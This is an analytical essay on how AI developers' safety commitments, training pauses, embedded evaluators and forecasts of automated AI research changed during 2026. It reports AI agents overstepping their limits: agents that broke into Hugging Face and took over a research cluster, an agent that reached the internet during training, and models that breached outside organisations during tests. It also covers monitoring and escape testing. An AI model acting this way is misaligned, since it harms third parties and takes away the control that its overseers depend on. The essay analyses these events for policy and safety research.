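Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Until February 2026, the policy committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whether or not other developers did the same. According to Semafor, once AI reached a certain threshold, Anthropic would have to stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe.

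The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are much stricter. For example, a developer whose models can greatly speed up research should be able to argue convincingly that no malicious insider, not even its chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these recommendations now include Security Level 4, a demanding standard from the research organisation RAND.

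Anthropic describes its reason as a collective action problem. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

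Anthropic gave up a safety commitment and named its rivals as a reason, and it would be hard to find more direct evidence of competitive pressure. But it also wrote that the situation it feared, in which a rival forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind, had "not yet arisen". Expecting that choice was enough for it to drop the commitment. Anthropic had other reasons too, since it had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid and couldn't yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

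The rewrite is much weaker evidence that automated research increased the pressure. By Anthropic's own index, Claude led under 1% of the company's AI R&D work in February, so most of the automation came later. Anthropic may have been anticipating faster research, but its argument about competitors would be the same if people still did all the research.

Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some have concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. GovAI reacted rather negatively at first, but stresses that Anthropic didn't weaken any existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. Both judgments can be right, because Anthropic kept its existing protections but gave up its promise about more dangerous models, which was the one most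 likely to delay it.

The new policy has also changed often, and Anthropic lists four further revisions between April and July 2026. The board must approve each change after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee the company, and Anthropic must publish what changed. These rules make it hard for Anthropic to weaken the policy secretly but don't prevent it from doing so openly.

### When Anthropic would still wait

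Anthropic didn't give up on delay entirely. An appendix to the February version describes three situations in which its behaviour would depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
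| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic promises no delay in that case, although close races are the most dangerous in the models of Armstrong and colleagues. The company also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

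Faster research affects how often the first row applies. A competitor 5 points behind on a capability index would need just over four months to cover that distance at 14 points a year, and about two months at twice that pace. If everyone speeds up, Anthropic will find it harder to claim that no competitor will "soon" have a similar model. If only Anthropic speeds up, its lead grows and the commitment to delay applies more often.

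In the February version, Anthropic tied its definition of a highly capable model to its threshold for automated R&D, and in November it told investors that it had met the threshold. If the two are still linked and Anthropic has a significant lead, it may already have to delay. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has that lead, and a company that wants to keep going can claim that a rival is close.

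### Training pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI first restricted its most exposed systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

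The breach was one reason, and another was early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level OpenAI classes as Critical. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended and restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller runs continued in the meantime, along with some other research and work on customer products.

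OpenAI's second pause was shorter but covered more. It began on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models and stopped using them internally with tools. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that these agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. Some of these weaknesses let the agents reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

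Anthropic's pause got less attention. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had revealed that its models had breached three organisations during such evaluations.

| Pause | What came before it | What stopped | Length | What continued |
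|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Smaller runs, some other research, products |
| OpenAI, September | An agent reaching the internet during training | Training, testing and tool use with the most capable models | 11 days | Attempts by agents to break out, so that OpenAI could find weaknesses |
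| Anthropic, summer | Breaches of three organisations during tests | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Training in lower-risk environments |

Each of these pauses followed a failure. Astra is a partial exception, since OpenAI tightened its controls in response to evidence of what the model might be able to do. The September failure was much less serious than the one in July, so OpenAI may have become quicker to pause.

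Automation probably helped shorten the September pause. OpenAI's agents did much of the searching for escape routes in its large research network, which would have taken people longer. This is some evidence that AI can speed up safety work as well as dangerous work. But agents can miss weaknesses, and OpenAI had also overestimated its network's safety after the summer repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

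OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. Training had already been running again for three weeks. A rival that wanted to slow down for as long as OpenAI did would have had no reliable way to know when OpenAI started again.

### Releases held back

Companies have also held models back before they could harm anyone outside the company. OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over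 Safety Concerns*.

These are better examples of caution than a pause after a break-in. They also have a commercial explanation, because customers don't want an agent that takes actions they haven't authorised. OpenAI's customers also didn't wait long for a newer model, since the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Delaying a release also does little to slow the feedback loop between AI and AI research. A company that keeps a model to itself loses sales, but its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Anthropic had at least three such models when METR assessed its speed. A pause in internal use, like OpenAI's in September, directly reduces research time. Counting delayed releases as slowdowns would therefore exaggerate how much speed the companies have given up.

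### What the pauses cost

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If it had made no progress in that time, it would have lost about 1 point on Epoch AI's index at the recent pace of 14 points a year, or 1.8 points if its rivals were moving 1.9 times as fast. The true loss was probably smaller because much of its research continued.

Rivals probably gained little from pauses that short. Anthropic had restricted some of its training that same summer, and OpenAI still launched GPT-6 Astra in early September. The pauses show that a company can stop for a few weeks despite competition, but they provide almost no evidence about what it would do if stopping meant losing its place at the frontier.

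The new monitoring system may slow OpenAI's work more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of the model use it covers, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. At that rate, a company with a fixed amount of computing power for such work would use about a sixth of it on monitoring, and so lose the equivalent of almost nine weeks of monitored work a year. OpenAI also expects its staff to stop any activity that triggers a top-level alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

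OpenAI's monitoring is probably the best evidence that a frontier developer will accept a lasting loss of speed for safety. But OpenAI had selfish reasons for the monitoring, because its agents had taken over one of its research clusters in July. It had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune.

Legal and political pressure also gave companies a reason to pause. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The state's attorney general accused the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid model development ahead of safety. No court ruling on these allegations has been reported so far. But a company that expects this kind of scrutiny may find pausing less damaging than carrying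 on, so the pauses are weaker evidence of how it would act if only its own staff knew about the danger.

OpenAI is also rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the rewrite to the breach and to Astra's capabilities. OpenAI says the change extends its safeguards across training as well as deployment. If so, OpenAI is adding restrictions as its models approach a dangerous threshold, whereas Anthropic removed a restriction. It will be easier to judge whether OpenAI has really become stricter once it has to apply the new rules to a model it wants to release.

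### Anthropic's conditions for slowing down

If companies will make only short pauses on their own, a longer slowdown would require them to act together. On 4 June 2026, in the same post that reported its eightfold increase in code, Anthropic wrote that this would require several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each would need to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

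Anthropic said it "would expect" to slow down or pause if a system for verifying a joint pause existed and the other developers took part. This wording is weaker than a commitment. Anthropic argued that a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would achieve much less because it would mostly change who was in front. It also promised to research the verification systems that a joint pause would need.

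Verification is the hardest of these conditions to meet. Anthropic thinks it would be harder in some ways than verifying nuclear arms control, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo and uses chips that have many other purposes. Countries took decades to build the inspections and trust behind earlier treaties. The Council on Foreign Relations also treats the shortage of time as a central obstacle. Automated research makes the shortage worse, because if new models arrive sooner, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate would have to deal with several more generations of them.

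The critics doubted Anthropic's motives more than its reasoning. David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of warning about a catastrophe and racing ahead anyway, Outlook Business reports. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, argued that Anthropic didn't want a pause and was using the idea to prepare for its sale of shares. But Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, thought the proposal was less far-fetched than it would have seemed not long before.

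Marcus's accusation is hard to test because a conditional promise requires no action until its conditions are met. A company that never wanted to slow down could have published the same post as one that wanted to but feared losing its lead to someone less careful. Whether Anthropic works to bring about those conditions is better evidence of its intentions than the post.

### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

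Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", as ETV Bharat quotes him. He connected this call to automated research, naming AI's growing ability to build its successors as the main driver of recent progress.

He proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. The industry would then coordinate on how fast to progress, and finally governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, which doesn't require anyone to slow down. The other two steps depend on other companies and governments.

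OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Zuckerberg pointed to the delay of Muse and implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He has a point that individual companies can hold back a bad model, but delaying a release has little effect on the speed of research, which was Amodei's concern. President Trump praised AI executives for "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let the companies continue to police themselves, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

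METR was already assessing Anthropic's pace when the essay came out, and in November it reported that the pace had roughly doubled in a year. Anthropic appeared to be asking everyone to slow down while it was moving faster than ever.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions to METR's report, largely accepted its finding. In the same post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research and noted METR's view that the pace could increase further by default. He cited METR's work as an example of what outside evaluators can achieve. He also promised new safety and security measures, but did not promise to slow down.

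METR's finding is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than it looks. The unreleased models in its graph finished training between July and October, so much of the research behind them took place before Amodei's essay. A slowdown that began in September would mainly affect later models. But Anthropic's November statement to investors is some evidence of hypocrisy, because it relied partly on progress the company expected from future models. Anthropic would have had less reason to expect that progress if it planned to slow down substantially.

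Anthropic has asked since June for a slowdown that includes its rivals, and its behaviour is consistent with that. Race models predict the same behaviour from a company that would prefer everyone to pause but won't pause alone. Anthropic was also preparing for what might become the largest initial public offering ever, which gave it a financial reason not to slow down. This suggests that a sincere call for restraint from the head of a leading company isn't enough to restrain that company, though it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong.

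### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluation is the part of Amodei's plan that has progressed furthest. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have desks, company computers and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

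METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can remove only material in narrow, preset categories, and that METR can publicly object if it thinks the cuts go too far. These terms seem better than those for METR's earlier assessment of Anthropic's speed, from which Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence. How much better they are depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories, since it still regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive.

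OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems secretly work against their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for understanding AI behaviour; and Goodfire, which examines what happens inside a model as it runs.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Size or scope |
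|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access close to an employee's |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour that existing tests may have missed | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks |
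| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

The OpenAI arrangements are narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for this kind of work yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

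According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its own limits in public as essential to the deal. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but hasn't kept Altman's promise, and he suspects that Goodfire's role is closer to contract work.

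A dispute over firings makes the restrictions on conversations look worse. In October OpenAI fired three safety employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

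Anthropic's arrangements have a different weakness. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work. METR, by contrast, takes no payment for its evaluations. Anthropic and Accenture also already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it examines.

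Competition helped to spread this idea. Anthropic made a public commitment, and its main rival, OpenAI, almost immediately promised to match it. Companies can evidently copy each other's precautions as well as their shortcuts. But OpenAI adopted a weaker version, and the commitment was a small sacrifice compared with giving up months of research. A precaution that slows research more might not spread so easily.

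None of the published terms lets an evaluator stop a training run or delay a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the work "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on real decisions. Evaluators could still slow a company down indirectly, for example if a bad report alarmed its customers or regulators.

They could also help companies verify a joint slowdown, because METR now has staff or agreements at two leading rivals, but METR would need permission to compare the pace of research at both. Its team at Anthropic has to keep its work secret even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also means nobody can yet tell either Anthropic or OpenAI whether the other has slowed down.

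### The accord, the talks with China and state laws

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and doesn't restrict how fast anyone develops AI. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and the Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. ITPro notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as support for the accord, so the accord may have made it harder for OpenAI to abandon evaluators altogether.

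A few days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to discuss AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could stop one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. It could also eventually become a place to negotiate limits, but the two governments haven't announced any.

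State laws have more force than voluntary commitments because companies can't withdraw from them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and reporting. Neither law limits how fast companies can develop AI, but both could slow development slightly, since a company that has to report an accident has more reason to take the time to prevent one.

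Anthropic's conditions from June are a useful measure of the progress of these arrangements. The accord includes several frontier developers, all of them American. The talks with China include a second country but don't commit any developer to anything. Embedded evaluators could do some of the verification if companies let them compare what they see. None of these arrangements defines what would trigger a slowdown, what would end it or who would decide.

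## What researchers and forecasters expect

Companies and governments have less time to agree on a slowdown if AI is about to take over AI research. Forecasts of when that will happen range from 2027 to the middle of the century, largely because different people are predicting different events. Very few forecasts cover how developers will treat their rivals in the meantime.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

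For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They had invited 182, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the participants worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked for nonprofits. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, and the rest through papers and conference workshops on related subjects.

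Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected roughly the same sequence, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Later tests support that expectation, since agents ran experiments well but responded poorly when the experiments failed.

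Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about a shortage of compute.

Researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through small improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need a conceptual breakthrough. The developers' staff said they regularly discussed the subject at work and that their leaders encouraged this. One PhD student said that academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The split doesn't show who is right, because people inside the companies have watched earlier objections fail, but the companies also attract believers and have investors to impress.

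Competition came up mainly when Field and colleagues asked whether developers would release models that can do AI research. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, ten expected developers to keep such models to themselves, four expected a public release and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, saying that 17 of 25 expected advanced models to be increasingly reserved for internal use. People argued in 12 interviews that a release would help rivals, and in ten that scarce compute would be worth more in the company's own research than in serving customers. A former employee of a frontier developer guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries.

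Competition can also push developers to release their models. The need for revenue and investment came up in ten interviews, and a startup founder pointed out that holding a model back is expensive for a company that has to raise billions every year. One PhD student expected developers to withhold their best model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it.

The conflict between commercial pressure and safety came up in only three interviews, while 17 mentioned AI advancing faster than people's ability to understand or control it. The low count is weak evidence that researchers aren't worried about racing, because no planned question was directly about it. One professor described the feedback loop, predicting that once people become the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

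Participants disagreed about red lines, meaning limits whose crossing should trigger a strong response from developers or governments. One frontier researcher thought it would be "a nightmare" to verify that companies were complying. Others worried that limits would block useful work if set too early and be useless if set too late.

### How likely is a threefold acceleration?

The interviews produced few probabilities, but METR (2025) asked for them in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict. The survey included eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records in general forecasting competitions.

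The main question was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so using twice the compute with algorithms that need half as much for the same result counts as a fourfold increase. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year over those six years, or a millionfold in total. A threefold acceleration would then require it to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

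| Median probability | AI forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year | over 18% | under 0.5% |

METR concludes that seeing AI compete with people on month-long projects would resolve most of the two groups' disagreement about acceleration. Even then, both groups would put the chance of a threefold acceleration at only about one in five. This may be because of a shortage of compute, or because the two-year period has to start by the beginning of 2027, although a very fast second year could make up for a slow first one. However, the AI forecasters thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could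 replace human researchers.

The two groups disagreed much more about how acceleration would affect the world. They still disagreed when told to assume that progress had become three or even ten times as fast. The AI forecasters generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to prevent such a change.

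METR calls these results only suggestive because the groups were tiny and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR later found that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, but this doesn't settle the survey's question either, because the finding covers one company and is based on benchmark scores rather than effective compute.

### Dates for different milestones

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a probability for AI research without people in *Import AI 455*. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an "Automated Coder" in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version of that group's model, summarised in METR's *Notes*. FRI asked a panel of experts about AGI for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The growth model in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*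 has no calendar date because its timeline starts when AI does all the research.

| Source | Event | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | An AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement | At least 60% likely by the end of 2028 | May 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | A company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Median of mid-2028 | April 2026 |
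| Kwa, METR | AI has automated 99% of AI R&D | About 2032 | February 2026 |
| FRI's expert panel | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | Progress is ten times as fast as today | About 17 months after AI does all the research | September 2026 |

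These forecasts conflict less than their dates suggest because they concern different milestones. A company could stop needing human programmers in 2028, still need people to choose its research projects in 2031, and build nothing that beats the best lawyers and managers until 2050. The median forecast from FRI's panel was only an 80% chance that most of its members will agree AGI exists before 2100. Combined with the median of 2050, this implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, though combining group medians gives only a crude estimate.

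Combining forecasts is even riskier. If AI starts doing all the research at the end of 2028, the 17-month calculation puts the tenfold pace in about May 2030. But Clark forecasts only that a system "could plausibly" build its successor, not that a company will hand over all its research. He also thinks the first demonstration will probably involve a small model, since frontier models cost far more and take a lot of people's work.

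Clark bases his forecast mainly on public evidence. For example, the best score on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, rose from 16.9% in October 2024 to 64.4% in February 2026. He thinks AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but he is less sure about research. He says AI has produced nothing as striking since Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, and he counts this as weak evidence against his forecast.

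### Who changed their forecasts in November

The AI Futures Project had changed its forecast dates several times before METR reported on Anthropic. It published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. By April 2026 his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the project said its dates had moved slightly earlier again.

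After METR's report, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming "in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a different milestone from the Automated Coder, so the dates aren't directly comparable. But if AI has to automate coding before an explosion can start, his forecast for the Automated Coder is now at least several months earlier.

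In December, the group moved its dates back largely because it had come to expect AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR then found a big speed-up at a company that still employs human programmers, which undermines that reason for the later dates and helps explain this revision.

Others changed their minds too:

- Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, now sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", as quoted in Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*. He wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.
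- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, Mowshowitz reports.
- METR's Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. According to Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, she estimates that AI has made Anthropic's research work about ten times as fast.

If Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, and making research work ten times as fast only doubles the pace of progress, then the returns to extra research effort diminish steeply, which makes runaway acceleration less likely. Linch, who wants governments to consider a pause, instead expects the doubling to lead to fourfold and then eightfold acceleration.

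Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less than 50% likely, and that the AI Futures Project is too confident about that year. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also warns against treating a forecast of 2027 as a promise, since about half of events should happen later than a good forecaster's median date.

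Sceptics of an intelligence explosion had reasons not to change their minds. One wrote that METR's report "is missing too much", referring to Anthropic's redactions. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's November data showed only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's. This was despite OpenAI saying that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours had risen from 13% in March to 35% in October.

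METR's report justifies revising forecasts somewhat, particularly for people who had expected almost no acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But revising a forecast by several years would mean relying heavily on one company and on evidence that most forecasters haven't seen.

### What expert opinion can show

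Expert forecasts are most useful for showing what well-informed people find plausible and what evidence would change their minds. They are much less reliable for predicting when something will happen. Several of the people who changed their forecasts in November know each other well and read each other's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers. Mother Jones points out that Cotra and Christiano are married, and that METR has acknowledged "strong social ties" between some of its staff and AI companies.

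Company employees know things that outsiders don't, but a forecast of rapid progress can also help their employer raise money. Employees may not know how much AI is speeding up their research either. After METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". Anthropic had earlier predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at about 6%, using its own definition of the term. It will soon be easy to check Anthropic's prediction if people agree on what it meant.

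Who answers a survey can affect the results more than the questions do. Epoch AI describes 421 people who forecast AI progress for 2025, most of them recruited through a newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. That seems to include physical work, so it is a harder goal than the one FRI's panel considered, yet their median date is 20 years earlier than the panel's. The different definitions can't explain this gap, because the harder goal should have the later date. The 25 people in Field and colleagues' study were also self-selected, since 86% of those invited didn't take part.

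Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concludes from recent results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes a similar mistake by its author, who had expected AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks but found it was about 20 times as long.

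These errors are a reason to take early dates seriously, but not to shift every forecast earlier by the same amount. Forecasters could underestimate progress on benchmarks and still expect AI to direct research sooner than it will.

### Forecasting the race itself

All the dated forecasts above are about what AI will be able to do or how fast it will improve. Mowshowitz notes that his forecast would move later if companies or governments slowed development, but he doesn't say how likely he thinks that is. Linch claims that each company keeps automating because it sees its rivals as more reckless. That may explain their behaviour, but it isn't a prediction that anyone could check.

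Two questions would test it better. Both cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2028:

1. Will at least one of them stop all training of its most capable model for 30 days in a row, citing safety, while at least one of the others keeps training? The answer is yes if the company or an outside evaluator with access confirms it by 30 September 2028. Pauses for maintenance or under a court order don't count.
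2. Will at least one of them remove or weaken a published commitment to delay training or release, and name competition as a reason? Three judges, chosen in advance, would decide by majority whether the change weakens the commitment. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite would have counted.

A survey should ask forecasters for each probability twice to learn how they think faster AI research affects the race. They would give one estimate assuming that, by 30 June 2027, outside evaluators have found that research has doubled in pace at two or more of the companies, and another assuming that evaluators have not found this. A forecaster who puts the chance of a long pause at 15% in the first case and 30% in the second expects less restraint when research speeds up.

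The gap between the two answers could still mislead, because faster progress may bring more accidents. The training pauses of 2026 came after accidents, so a forecaster could expect more pauses in the faster case even if competitive pressure is stronger there. Asking forecasters to assume the same number of serious accidents in both cases would remove much of this problem.
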